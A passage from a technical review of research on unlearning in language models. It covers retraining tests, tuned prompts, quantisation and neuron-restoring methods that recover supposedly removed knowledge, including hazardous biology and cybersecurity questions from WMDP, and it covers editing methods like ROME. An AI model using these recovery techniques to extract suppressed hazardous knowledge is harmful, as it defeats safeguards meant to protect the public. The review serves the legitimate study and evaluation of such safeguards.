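$$U^{*}=\arg\min_{U}\;\max_{\text{Attack}}\;\mathbb{E}_{(V,T)}\Big[\text{Accuracy}_V\big(\text{Attack}_T(U_{T\cup V}(\theta))\big)\Big].$$

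The best unlearning procedure is the one that leaves the strongest attack with the lowest accuracy on V. The results come from only one kind of attack, so they are a lower bound on what an attacker could recover.

They used four datasets:

| Dataset | Facts to forget | Retain set |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Major events of the 20th century and the years they happened | Educational web text |
| MMLU | Questions from a broad test of general knowledge, regrouped into ten categories, of which five serve as T and V | The other five categories |
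| WMDP-Deduped | 785 questions on hazardous biology and cybersecurity | Educational web text |
| Random Birthdays | Randomly generated names with random years of birth | Some of the MMLU categories |

WMDP-Deduped is a smaller version of the benchmark by Li and colleagues. The original has 3,260 questions in these two subjects, but some ask the same thing. For example, two ask about the purpose of the same program in the 2014 Jeep Cherokee, so training a model on one would teach it the answer to the other. Deeb and Roger removed duplicates and questions that test a skill, such as working out what a piece of code returns.

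Each dataset had five parts of 157 questions. Four parts (628 questions) formed T, and the fifth formed V. The main model was Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o rewrote the questions as plain statements. Deeb and Roger used the statements for unlearning and the multiple-choice versions for retraining and testing.

They tested gradient difference, RMU and a method called Random Incorrect Answer, which trains the model on statements containing each of the wrong answers. In the main results, unlearning could reduce accuracy on retained questions by at most 5 per cent of its original value. For the attack, they tried six learning rates with up to six passes through T and kept the best result. This favours the attacker, which is appropriate when testing whether information has been removed.

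Gradient difference and RMU both lowered accuracy on the forgotten facts considerably, while training on wrong answers lowered it less. For the three datasets the model had learned in its original training, retraining then brought accuracy on V close to its level before unlearning. Deeb and Roger also retrained the RMU model that Li and colleagues had released and recovered most of the lost accuracy. They did the same with RepNoise, a method designed to make harmful fine-tuning difficult, after a wide enough search for good training settings.

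### What a recovery rate means

Deeb and Roger summarise each result as a recovery rate:

$$\text{Recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy on }V\text{ of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy on }V\text{ of the original model after retraining}}.$$

The original model gets the same retraining because practice with the question format can raise any model's score, even if it already knew the facts. For facts learned in the original training, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent for every unlearning method tested.

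Suppose, for illustration, that the original model scores 0.75 after retraining and the unlearned model scores 0.66. The recovery rate is then 0.66 / 0.75 = 88 per cent. But a model that knew nothing would still get about a quarter of four-option questions right, so its recovery rate would be 0.25 / 0.75, or 33 per cent. On these numbers, the scale effectively runs from 33 to 100. Subtracting the guesses from both scores gives

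$$\frac{0.66-0.25}{0.75-0.25}=0.82.$$

We get the same figure if we assume that a model answers a fraction $k$ of the questions from knowledge and the rest at random, so that its accuracy is $k+(1-k)/4$. Then $k$ is 67 per cent for the original model and 55 per cent for the unlearned model. Unlearning would have removed 18 per cent of the knowledge, rather than the 12 per cent calculated from raw accuracy.

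This correction matters more when the original model is weak. If it scored only 0.40, a recovery rate of 88 per cent would mean an accuracy of 0.352, and only 68 per cent of the advantage over guessing would remain. Sampling error adds uncertainty, which Deeb and Roger put at up to 5.5 percentage points for each accuracy. Moving the 0.66 accuracy by that much in either direction gives corrected rates from 71 to 93 per cent. These rates are all far above zero, but the 88 per cent figure does not mean that 88 per cent of the knowledge survived.

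The 25 per cent baseline only approximates the proper one, which is the score a filtered model would get after the same retraining. One question in the Years dataset is when Juan Carlos I became King of Spain, with 1971, 1973, 1975 and 1978 as the options. A model that had lost the date could still infer it if it had retained the fact that Franco died in November 1975. If inferences like this let a filtered model score 0.45, the corrected rate in the example would fall to 0.21 / 0.30, or 70 per cent. Probably no fact about real events is fully independent of the rest of the training data.

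### Facts taught by fine-tuning

No such inference is possible with Random Birthdays, because a random name carries no information about a random year. Deeb and Roger confirmed this by retraining a model that had never seen any of the birthdays. Its best accuracy on V was 31.2 per cent. Picking the best result from many training settings would by itself raise the score a little above 25 per cent.

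The model had to learn these birthdays by fine-tuning before it could unlearn them, and the results were very different. RMU still had a high recovery rate, but the rates for gradient difference and training on wrong answers were below 35 per cent. If the original model answered nearly every question correctly, a model with no knowledge of the birthdays would have about the same rate. Judging by this test, these two simple methods removed most of the information.

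An earlier version of the paper reported the opposite, that retraining recovered the forgotten information. Its dataset accidentally listed a few names more than once, with different birthdays. A conference reviewer asked about duplicates, and Deeb and Roger replaced them. The recovery under those two methods then largely disappeared, so a small flaw in a dataset can evidently reverse the result of such a test.

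The birthdays might also have been hidden in some way that retraining on T can't undo. To check, Deeb and Roger built a model in which they knew the facts were hidden. They taught it the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98 per cent correctly. They then froze those layers and ran unlearning on the second half, so the facts had to remain in the first. They also trained the model to retain other people's birthdays, so that unlearning couldn't suppress all of them. Accuracy fell to 35 per cent on the unlearned birthdays and 82 per cent on the retained ones. Retraining quickly brought the unlearned ones back to 83 per cent. The test can therefore detect at least one fairly selective kind of hiding, although Deeb and Roger are unsure how well this result applies to hiding that arises naturally. They expect the test would miss facts that are each hidden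 separately in a different part of the network.

TOFU, like Random Birthdays, teaches its facts by fine-tuning, so the Random Birthdays result is a reason to doubt that success on TOFU carries over to knowledge from the original training.

The same kind of network held both sorts of fact, so sharing weights with other knowledge doesn't always stop gradient difference from deleting something. The facts differed in how the network learned them. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse. A historical date, by contrast, appears in many documents, and the model may use it in learning other things. Such facts could become entangled during long training, which would support a limit, or current methods could simply be able to remove only shallow changes, which would support a missing technique. The experiment can't decide between these explanations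 because it used only one dataset of fine-tuned facts.

### Whether the tests put the answers in

In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) doubt that the usual tests can show whether unlearning worked, arguing that they can both overstate and understate its success.

Their most relevant experiment uses Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU, so it can't have known TOFU's invented authors. They fine-tuned it on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions from TOFU and then tested it on held-out questions about different people. Accuracy should have stayed at chance, but it rose significantly. The model had no knowledge of these people to recover, so the gain must have come from regularities in the questions. The names alone might provide some, since one TOFU author, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, comes from Kuwait City.

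Prompts can also carry information. In one attack that Feng and colleagues examine, a search program tunes a 100-token string to place before each question. With this string, an unlearned model correctly answers nearly 55 per cent of about 1,300 biology questions. At 2 bits per answer, specifying that many answers takes about 1,300 × 0.55 × 2 = 1,430 bits. A 100-token string from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry about 1,500 bits, so in principle the prompt could contain the answers.

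This is only an upper limit on what the string could carry. The search used fewer than ten example questions, so it's hard to see how the answers to the other 1,290 would have got in, unless they came through the original model, which is also used in the search. Feng and colleagues tested a case where answers could more easily get into the string. They trained a small Llama model on the test questions until it had memorised them, then tuned a string on that model. Placing the string before the questions raised the accuracy of the ordinary model, which had not had this training, from 39.9 to 53.8 per cent. So a tuned prompt can raise test scores even when the model has no unlearned knowledge to reveal. It is still unclear whether this happened in the earlier attack.

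Their remaining objection is that the results depend on the form of the answers. A multiple-choice question can be scored by whether the model assigns the highest probability to the correct letter or to the text of the correct answer. Fine-tuning the unlearned models restored the original accuracy when Feng and colleagues scored letters, but not when they scored texts, particularly after NPO. The tuned prompt gave 53.9 per cent accuracy with letters and 26.3 per cent when the model had to write out the answer. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Pal, 2025) compared twelve unlearning methods and also found that multiple-choice accuracy gives a narrow picture that often overstates the success of unlearning.

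The held-out fact test addresses part of this criticism. It uses no tuned prompts, and retraining on T can't directly teach the facts in V. Its results also don't depend on the attack using the same format as the unlearning, a match that Feng and colleagues found makes relearning easier.

A held-out test doesn't control for cues that T and V share. The Phi-1.5 experiment was a held-out test, and a model that never had the knowledge still appeared to recover it. The necessary control is to retrain a model that doesn't have the facts, which Deeb and Roger did only for Random Birthdays. For the other datasets, they relied on removing duplicates and separating subjects. Dividing by the original model's score doesn't help, because that model already has the facts and its score depends less on the cues.

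Still, cues could explain the whole result only if they were strong enough to bring a model with no knowledge most of the way back to its original accuracy on three unrelated datasets. In the Years question about Spain, the wrong options are nearby years, so a model has little to exploit except real knowledge. Feng and colleagues themselves cite a case in which fine-tuning an RMU model on five examples from the retain set raised its accuracy on hazardous biology from 29.9 to 62.4 per cent, close to the original model's 64.4. Five examples can't contain the answers to more than a thousand questions. The finding that most of the knowledge survived is therefore fairly secure, though the figure of 88 per cent is not.

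The test also measures only whether a model can recognise the right answer. Recognition is enough to show that information is in the weights, since a model needs information about the date to pick 1975 from four similar years. It's less informative about misuse, where a model has to produce an answer without seeing the options. Feng and colleagues recommend that evaluators report results across several answer formats and state how much information an attack may supply.

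### Recovery by questioning

Microsoft Research's post *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (30 November 2026) presents a test that leaves the weights unchanged. In the underlying paper, *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on all 200 TOFU authors. They then tried to remove two of the authors with NPO, two variants of it, and RMU. TOFU's forget quality was between 0.77 and 0.999, far above the usual threshold of 0.05.

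Gupta and colleagues then used another language model to reword the 40 questions about these authors in eight styles, and to revise the wordings that failed. They used a third model to rate how much of the correct answer each reply gave away. By this measure, 72.8 per cent of replies leaked under NPO and 84.3 per cent under RMU, compared with 87.5 per cent before unlearning. If these numbers are right, forget quality failed to detect nearly all of the remaining knowledge, which can happen when a statistical test uses only 40 questions.

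However, the judge counted replies as leaks too readily. It gave each reply a score between 0 and 1, and anything above 0.2 counted as a leak. When a human checked ten replies, the judge's verdict was right in seven. In one of the other three, the judge gave 0.739 to a reply that described an author's parents as an architect and a journalist, when the answer to be forgotten was a florist and a game developer.

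The paper also reports no score for a model that never saw the two authors, a control that is needed in light of Feng and colleagues' work. Its main example of recovery is Al-Kuwaiti's birthplace, Kuwait City, which a model could guess from his name. Other replies are much harder to explain as guesses. One reproduced, word for word, a long sentence about how the professions of another author's parents had influenced his style. Some of the information clearly survived, but we can't tell how much from the leak rates.

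Translating the questions into seven other languages produced leaks in only 2.95 per cent of 1,116 replies. This is weak evidence of forgetting because this test used a different measure, which counted words shared with the reference answer. A reply in Arabic or Hindi would share almost no words with an English reference, even if it revealed the fact. Gupta and colleagues warn against comparing the two rates directly.

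Their results are more consistent with those for Random Birthdays than they first appear. Both studies used facts taught by fine-tuning, and in both, RMU left a lot of the information in the weights. Gradient difference, which did well on Random Birthdays, keeps lowering an answer's probability after the answer has become improbable, whereas NPO largely stops. Some methods may remove facts learned in fine-tuning while others only hide them.

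### Tests that add no information

Some evidence avoids the objection about re-teaching altogether. Developers often round a model's weights to fewer digits to save memory, which is called quantisation. Yoon and colleagues cite work in which this ordinary step revealed information that researchers had assumed was forgotten. Rounding uses only the weights, so it can't add anything about the answer. If $Q$ is the rounding, then

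$$I\big(Q(U(\theta)),Y\big)\le I\big(U(\theta),Y\big).$$

Whatever a rounded model knows, the unrounded one already contained.

Changing how one scores the answers also adds nothing to the model. Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) describes a study by Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap in a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic. They tested 23 public models that had undergone unlearning on 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. On the standard test, accuracy had dropped towards chance. Shone and Dunlap then compared the probabilities the models gave to the text of each answer. In 14 of the models, the right text still ranked first for most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly.

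This differs from what Feng and colleagues saw, where models appeared to know more when scored on answer letters than on answer texts, so neither scoring method is reliable on its own. A model without the knowledge might also prefer the correct text fairly often, because correct answers can sound more plausible than invented ones. A filtered model would be the proper comparison here too.

Shone and Dunlap also looked at how unlearning hid the models' answers. In the models that did best on the standard test, certain neurons had become 20 to 100 times more active on cybersecurity text, which added noise and disrupted the calculation. After gradient ascent or NPO, the models seemed to compute the answer in the middle layers and suppress it near the end. In some models, restoring a small group of altered neurons brought the lost answers back, while restoring random neurons did almost nothing.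 The Chinese press account *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (凤凰网, 2026) puts the group at a few dozen out of about 460,000. Copying neurons from the original model does bring in some information, but so few are unlikely to contain the answers to hundreds of questions. They seem much more likely to control whether the model gives answers stored elsewhere.

Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, want to detect suppressed knowledge without attacking the model at all. For each question about a subject, they write a version that leaves out who or what it is about. They run both through the model and subtract the activations at one layer:

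$$\Delta v_i=h(q_i)-h(a_i),$$

where $q_i$ is the original question and $a_i$ the anonymous one. The subtraction should cancel what comes from the wording and leave what comes from the subject. Their hypothesis is that these differences point in similar directions when the model knows the subject and scatter when it doesn't.

One of their measures of scatter is an entropy. If the rows of a matrix $Z$ are the differences, then

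$$S_2=-\log_2\operatorname{tr}(K^2),\qquad K=\frac{ZZ^{\top}}{\operatorname{tr}(ZZ^{\top})}.$$

Four differences that all point the same way give $S_2=0$. Four of equal length at right angles to one another give $S_2=2$.

Peleg and colleagues compared 96 questions about Harry Potter with 100 about TOFU's invented authors, in ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Scatter was higher for the invented authors in every model. But the Harry Potter questions all concern one fictional world, while the 100 TOFU questions must cover at least five authors, since each author has only 20. The differences would probably scatter somewhat even in a model that knew all the authors well. A cleaner test would measure the same model before and after it learned the TOFU authors.

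The results after unlearning are weaker. Across 44 or 45 unlearned models, more scatter was associated with less recovery when the attacker put examples in the prompt, but the rank correlation was only about −0.5, which accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation. Recovery under other attacks was related to other measures, and the direction of the relationship changed with the attack. A developer therefore can't yet use scatter to certify removal. Deeb and Roger also point out that simple probes of RMU models' activations find little, yet people can still jailbreak those models into giving the information, so the weights may still hold information that the probes miss.

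### Whether the information could have been removed

All of this evidence is about what particular methods failed to remove. In Deeb and Roger's formula, the developer searches over every possible unlearning procedure $U$, but the experiment covers only three. It therefore supports only the weak claim that today's gradient methods can't remove the information. Sondej and Yang (2025) already claim better results with a more selective method in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*.

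One of Deeb and Roger's experiments makes the failures look even less like evidence of a limit. If information survived because removing it would damage other knowledge, methods free to do that damage should have removed it. Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly on the Years dataset that accuracy on retained questions fell to 25 per cent, but accuracy on the forgotten facts still returned to a high level after retraining. RMU had damaged other knowledge without removing the facts, which suggests that it targeted the wrong thing.

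According to Infobae, Shone and Dunlap nevertheless suspect that a trained model may be unable to completely forget cybersecurity knowledge that was missing from the forget set, because that knowledge may be connected with other subjects. Their conjecture is reasonable, but finding the switch that hides an answer doesn't show that the answer couldn't have been deleted.

Almost all of the evidence is also about facts, which Roger notes in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* are often the easiest thing to evaluate. It is hard to divide the ability to write code into independent halves, train a model on one and test it on the other. For facts, at least, methods that try to change the stored fact itself would more fairly test whether unlearning fails because of a limit in how neural networks store information.

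## Editing the parameters where a fact appears to be stored

Unlearning methods like gradient ascent and NPO may fail because they change the wrong parameters. If so, the same kind of fine-tuning should work much better when restricted to the parameters that store the fact. Research on finding and changing those parameters began with model editing, which replaces a fact instead of deleting it, for example by changing the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome.

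### Causal tracing and ROME

Each layer of a language model has two parts. Attention heads copy information from one token's position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the activations at each position separately. Both parts add their output to a running sum, which the next layer takes as input. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues asked which of these parts supply a fact. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of".

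In the first run, the investigator runs the model normally and saves every activation. Suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9. In the second run, the investigator adds random noise to the numbers that represent "Eiffel Tower", which obscures the name and lowers the probability to, say, 0.1. The third run repeats the noisy one but restores a single saved activation, such as the output of one MLP at the last token of the name. If the probability rises to 0.5, that activation has an effect of 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. Repeating the third run for every layer and position maps where the fact seems to enter the computation. Meng and colleagues found a peak at the MLPs in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name.

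Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats one of these MLPs as a memory much like the linear one described earlier. The first half of the MLP turns its input into a key, and a table of weights $W$ turns the key into a value. The editor computes the key $k_*$ that the name "Eiffel Tower" produces, averaged over several contexts. Gradient descent then finds a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Rome" when it replaces the MLP's output at that position. Finally, the editor changes the table so that the key returns the new value:

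$$\hat W=W+\frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}.$$

The added term is "rank-one", meaning one column of numbers multiplied by one row. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The table $C$ summarises the keys that ordinary text produces, and using its inverse reduces the edit along directions that other keys use heavily. In the two-fact memory, this would leave the second fact intact. A real layer receives far more keys than it has dimensions, so the edit can only keep the average disturbance to their outputs small, not eliminate it.

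ROME reliably changes the answer to the prompt, but the old answer can remain elsewhere in the model. Patil and colleagues recovered the original answers to edited facts by rephrasing the question and by reading the model's intermediate activations (cited in Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024, *Mechanistic Unlearning*).

### Editing a fact away from where it is stored

If causal tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best in the layers with the largest tracing effects. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) by editing facts at different layers and comparing each edit's success with the tracing effect there. The tracing effect did not predict which layer was best to edit, and an edit could work well in a layer where the effect was small.

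A successful edit doesn't show that the fact was stored where the editor made the change, because every layer adds to the same running sum and a later layer can cancel what an earlier one contributed. Suppose an early MLP adds 3 to the score for "Paris". An editor could change a later MLP so that it subtracts 3 from "Paris" and adds 3 to "Rome". The model now answers "Rome", just as it would if the editor had rewritten the early MLP, but the early weights still hold "Paris". Edits can therefore succeed at many layers even if the fact isn't stored in all of them.

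Causal tracing has a similar weakness. It restores activations, so it shows that information about the fact was present at some point in the computation, but the weights that supplied the information could be in an earlier layer. The finding by Hase and colleagues is therefore compatible with a fact stored in one small place, a fact spread over the whole network, or anything in between. It is evidence against using causal tracing to choose where to edit, but a better way of locating facts might still help.

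### Editing the layers that look facts up

Guo and colleagues think causal tracing selects the wrong components because it ranks them by their effect on the output. On their account, a model recalls an athlete's sport in two stages. Early MLPs look up the athlete and add information about the sport to the running sum, and later components extract that information and turn it into a word. Tracing favours the later components. For one set of facts, attribution patching, a faster approximation of causal tracing, selected 60 per cent of the parameters in the extraction MLPs but only 9 per cent of those in the lookup MLPs.

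To find the lookup stage, Guo and colleagues trained probes to read an athlete's sport from the activations after each layer. They chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest, which were layers 2 to 7 in the model Gemma-7B and layers 2 to 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They then fine-tuned different sets of components with the same loss. In one experiment, the goal was to make the models forget which athletes play basketball but remember the other athletes' sports:

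| Components changed | Accuracy on basketball players, original prompt (%) | Accuracy on basketball players, multiple choice (%) | General knowledge, MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2 | 11.0 | 61.3 |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 61.1 |
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 | 60.2 |
| All MLPs | 0.0 | 27.9 | 60.6 |
| The whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 | 59.5 |
| Chosen at random | 95.2 | 82.2 | 61.2 |

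On the original prompt, four of the six choices of which parameters to edit look equally good. But answers to the multiple-choice questions show that the two tracing methods mostly taught the models not to complete one particular sentence. However, changing the whole model worked almost as well as changing the lookup layers, and lowered general knowledge by less than two points. A model could also do well on this task by never answering "basketball", even if it still knew who plays it.

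In a stricter experiment, Guo and colleagues taught models a false sport for each of 16 or 64 athletes from three sports. They then applied Deeb and Roger's held-out fact test, retraining the models on the true sports of half the athletes and asking about the other half. Retraining recovered up to 63 per cent after edits guided by causal tracing, and about 20 per cent after edits to the lookup layers.

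The difference is large, but the lower figure may not mean that the true answer was erased. If these figures are accuracies, 20 per cent is below the 33 per cent expected from guessing among three sports. The model would still be giving the false sport it had firmly learned, which would keep the score low even if the true answer survived in the weights. The 63 per cent is well above guessing, so the edits guided by causal tracing clearly left information behind.

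Teaching a false answer also can't meet Deeb and Roger's definition of removal on this dataset. If the three sports are equally common, naming an athlete's sport takes $\log_2 3\approx1.58$ bits. Anyone who knows that the model's new answer is false can rule out that sport, and choosing between the other two takes only 1 bit. The edited weights therefore still reveal at least 0.58 bits about each athlete.

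Guo and colleagues report that edits to the whole model, to all MLPs and to randomly chosen components were competitive with the lookup edits in the retraining test. The experiment therefore shows that targeting the wrong components is harmful, but it gives much weaker evidence that targeting the right ones works better than editing without a target. On a more varied set of facts called CounterFact, retraining recovered no more than 7 per cent wherever the edit was made, so those results can't be used to rank the locations.

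### Facts planted in known weights

Guo and colleagues had to estimate where the facts were. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, avoided this problem by choosing the location themselves. They wrote the output of each MLP as a sum

$$\sum_i m_i v_i,$$

where the numbers $m_i$ depend on the input and the value vectors $v_i$ are fixed rows of weights. They first fine-tuned a model on 90 per cent of the TOFU questions. They then picked 10 per cent of its value vectors at random and trained only those on the remaining questions, so whatever the model learned about these questions went into the chosen vectors.

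Lee and colleagues then ran unlearning while changing either only the vectors that had received the facts or only a different random 10 per cent. They repeated this with NPO, RMU and two other methods on two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Their main measure was extraction strength, which is high when the model can complete an answer given only a little of it. They plotted forgetting against retention and took the area under the curve, where larger is better.

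Knowing the location made almost no difference. With NPO on the Llama model, the area was 0.619 for the right vectors and 0.625 for the wrong ones. None of the comparisons was statistically significant (every p-value was above 0.3). In a separate test, three published methods for locating knowledge did slightly worse than choosing vectors at random.

Lee and colleagues conclude that a model may achieve ideal unlearning through changes in several alternative regions. That can't be true if unlearning means removing the facts. In the runs that changed the wrong vectors, the vectors that had received the facts stayed frozen, so anyone with the unlearned weights still has those vectors unchanged. The changes elsewhere must have cancelled those vectors' effect on the output.

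Another of their experiments shows how complete this cancelling can be. They trained each region to reproduce the MLP outputs of the model that had never seen the forget set, and the wrong vectors did this about as well as the right ones. The study is therefore strong evidence that scores based on outputs can't distinguish deletion from cancellation, but it provides little evidence about whether knowing the location would help delete the facts.

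In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) also planted facts in known weights, and they attacked the models after unlearning. They further trained two open models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on ordinary text mixed with the personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups, and training on each group's details could change only that group's own randomly scattered 5 per cent of the eligible weights. Training on ordinary text could change all the weights. When each group had only 1 or 2 per cent of the weights, the models did not memorise the details reliably.

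Three groups supplied the forget set and three supplied the retain set. Boglioni and colleagues tested SimNPO, a variant of NPO that needs no reference model, and two methods that first try to locate the knowledge. One of those two, AlphaEdit, builds on ROME. They compared all three with an oracle that uses gradient difference but changes only the weights where the forget set was stored.

To measure how well each method targeted the right weights, Boglioni and colleagues computed the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the right set shows more sign of targeted change than one from outside it. A method that targets no better than chance scores 0.5. For email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO scored 0.515 and the other two methods scored no higher, even though the changes were scored in whichever way most favoured each method. The oracle, which is given the right set, scored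 0.915. SimNPO nevertheless came close to the oracle on the combined output scores, which agrees with Lee and colleagues' finding.

Boglioni and colleagues attacked the unlearned models by fine-tuning them on memorised details of other people, which nobody had tried to remove. They then asked for the forgotten details up to 200 times per person and counted how many of 100 people had a detail leak at least once. The attack resembles the held-out fact test. For email addresses, AlphaEdit and the other locating method leaked heavily, SimNPO leaked less, and the oracle leaked least. For numerical details such as phone numbers, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the oracle did.

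The oracle's loss could explain some or all of its robustness. The oracle differed from SimNPO in its loss as well as in which weights it changed, and the comparison didn't include gradient difference applied to all the weights. In Deeb and Roger's experiment, gradient difference removed most of the fine-tuned birthdays without any information about where they were stored.

Email addresses are also partly predictable from names, so some of the leaks may be guesses. In the larger model, SimNPO and the oracle mostly leaked the same people's addresses. This could be because some data are hard to unlearn, as Boglioni and colleagues suggest, or because those addresses are easy to guess. Testing a model that was not trained on these people's data would show how many leaks to expect from guessing.

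The oracle could target knowledge even though it was spread over many shared weights. The weights that held each group's details were scattered through the network, and training on ordinary text kept changing them too. The oracle still suppressed the forgotten details with only a moderate loss of general ability, and for email addresses it left the least for an attacker to recover. But by design, the people to forget and the people to keep were stored in separate weights. If real training stores them in the same weights, even knowing exactly which weights hold a fact might not help as much.

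Some evidence suggests that real training also leaves identifiable traces. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) identified single parameter vectors associated with hundreds of concepts in two open models. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors, while directly disabling them removed the associated knowledge and made attacks less successful. Guo and colleagues note as a limitation that, in an earlier version of this work, the only edits that removed the leftover knowledge were those given its location in advance.

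### Why the studies disagree

The three controlled studies seem to give different answers about whether location matters. They differ in the kind of knowledge, the way of locating it and the measure of success:

| | Guo and colleagues | Lee and colleagues | Boglioni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Mostly athletes' sports, learned in original training | Invented authors, learned by fine-tuning | Invented people's details, learned in continued training |
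| Location | Estimated with probes and patching | Chosen in advance | Chosen in advance |
| Scores on outputs | Little difference on the prompts used for editing | No significant difference | SimNPO, without aim, comes close to the oracle |
| Recovery after fine-tuning | Lowest for lookup layers, but edits without a location are competitive | Not reported | Lowest for the oracle on email addresses, equal to SimNPO on numerical details |

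Most of the disagreement comes from how the studies measured success. All three found that well-aimed edits had little or no advantage over the best alternatives on ordinary output scores. The differences appeared when Guo and colleagues changed the question format or retrained the models, and when Boglioni and colleagues attacked their models. The study by Guo and colleagues is especially useful because it found the contrast within the same models and the same facts, so the kind of knowledge can't explain it.

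The method used to locate facts also matters. Causal tracing often did worse than no localisation, so a study that relied on it would look like evidence against localisation in general. The kind of knowledge had a smaller but visible effect, since the oracle had an advantage for email addresses but not for numbers. None of the studies varied only whether a fact came from original training or later fine-tuning, so we can't tell from them how much that difference matters.

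### A secret that returns in a few steps

In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) trained a tiny language model with 810,496 parameters to recite a secret with near certainty. Causal tracing pointed to one of its 32 attention heads. Changing only that head's value weights, which determine what the head copies, reduced the secret's probability from 1 to 0.0000035 without making the model worse at predicting other text.

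Rupa and Andy then compared edits to different parts of the model by training each edited model on the secret until it gave the secret a probability above 0.9. This took one step when they had edited the value weights, two when they had edited the embedding (the table that turns characters into numbers), and three when they had edited the MLPs, with or without the value weights. The unedited model took two steps.

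Rupa and Andy argue that a secret which returns in one training step was never removed, but their experiment doesn't fully support this. The unedited model took two steps even though it already recites the secret and should need none, which suggests that the measure can't resolve differences this small. They also don't report a step count for a model that had never seen the secret, and a tiny model might learn a short string from scratch in three steps.

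In their other attack, they fine-tuned the edited model for fifty steps on background text that didn't include the secret, and the secret's probability stayed below 0.0026. This is better evidence that ordinary further training doesn't undo the edit, but background text may be a poor way to reactivate hidden facts. Testing whether held-out facts return would require a model with many secrets.

Rupa and Andy trained a version with nine secrets and then applied MEMIT, a successor to ROME that edits many facts at once. The probability of recall fell from 0.978 to 0.000084. A probe could still perfectly distinguish prompts that led to memorised text from other prompts, even on prompts it hadn't been trained on. But the probe detects a general sign of memorisation, and a prompt might still produce that sign after the model has lost the text that followed it. The result therefore doesn't show that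 the secrets themselves were still in the weights.

Their work gives another reason to be cautious about what a traced location shows. They repeated the experiment with eight secrets, each in a newly trained model. Every edit that covered nine or more heads suppressed the secret, and every edit that covered five or fewer failed. Training length also varied between these runs, so the number of heads may not be the cause of the difference. Still, the few heads with the largest tracing effects were evidently not always enough to control even the output.

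### What knowing the location has achieved

Knowing where a fact is stored should help more if unlearning fails for lack of a technique than if it fails because of how networks store information. So far, edits to well-chosen parameters have carried over better to new question formats and, in some comparisons, left less for an attacker to recover. They have also done slightly less damage, with a difference of two points in general knowledge in the basketball experiment. These results somewhat favour the missing-technique explanation, but the advantage over changing the whole model is small or untested.

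The null result of Lee and colleagues mostly reflects a measure that counts cancellation as success, so it gives little support for a limit. The low aim scores in *LACUNA* don't support one either. The facts in that experiment had a definite location and existing methods missed it, as one would expect if the technique for finding facts is missing.

The case for a limit is stronger for knowledge learned in the original training, because there may be no separate set of weights that stores it. Wybitul and colleagues treat this entanglement as a different property from where knowledge is stored. The planted facts can't test for it because the experimenters kept them separate from the start.

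A fairer test of whether targeting the right weights helps would combine the designs by planting facts in known weights, applying the same loss to those weights, to other weights and to the whole model, and then running the held-out fact test on all three. If targeting the right weights still gave no advantage, one of the main predictions of the missing-technique explanation would fail.

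## Editing methods designed to withstand retraining

Developers can improve on methods such as gradient ascent and RMU by choosing better weights to edit. They can also control how far an edit moves the weights, or which directions in the activations it changes. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 do this to withstand a relearning test, and the best of them leave much less for retraining to recover than the methods Deeb and Roger tried on facts from the original training.

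Earlier claims of this kind are a reason for caution. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, which trains a model against simulated attackers, and claimed that its safeguards would survive thousands of steps of fine-tuning. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) found that TAR added no resistance in image classifiers, although its developers had designed it for language models. Deeb and Roger's retraining had also overcome RepNoise.

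### Moving the weights further from where they started

Siddiqui and colleagues used small image classifiers so that it would be feasible to train a filtered model for comparison. Their main network, ResNet-18, has about 11 million parameters. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small pictures in ten classes, and then tried to make it unlearn 500 pictures of aeroplanes. They chose atypical pictures, which a network often gets wrong unless it has trained on them. The filtered model classified slightly under half of them correctly.

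Several existing methods brought the unlearned network down to about that level. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned each network on only the retained pictures. With some methods, including SCRUB (which changes the outputs) and Circuit Breakers (which changes the activations), accuracy on the forgotten pictures jumped to nearly 100 per cent, while the filtered model stayed at about 50 per cent. A network evidently doesn't learn to classify the forgotten pictures from the retained ones, so the unlearned networks must still have held the information.

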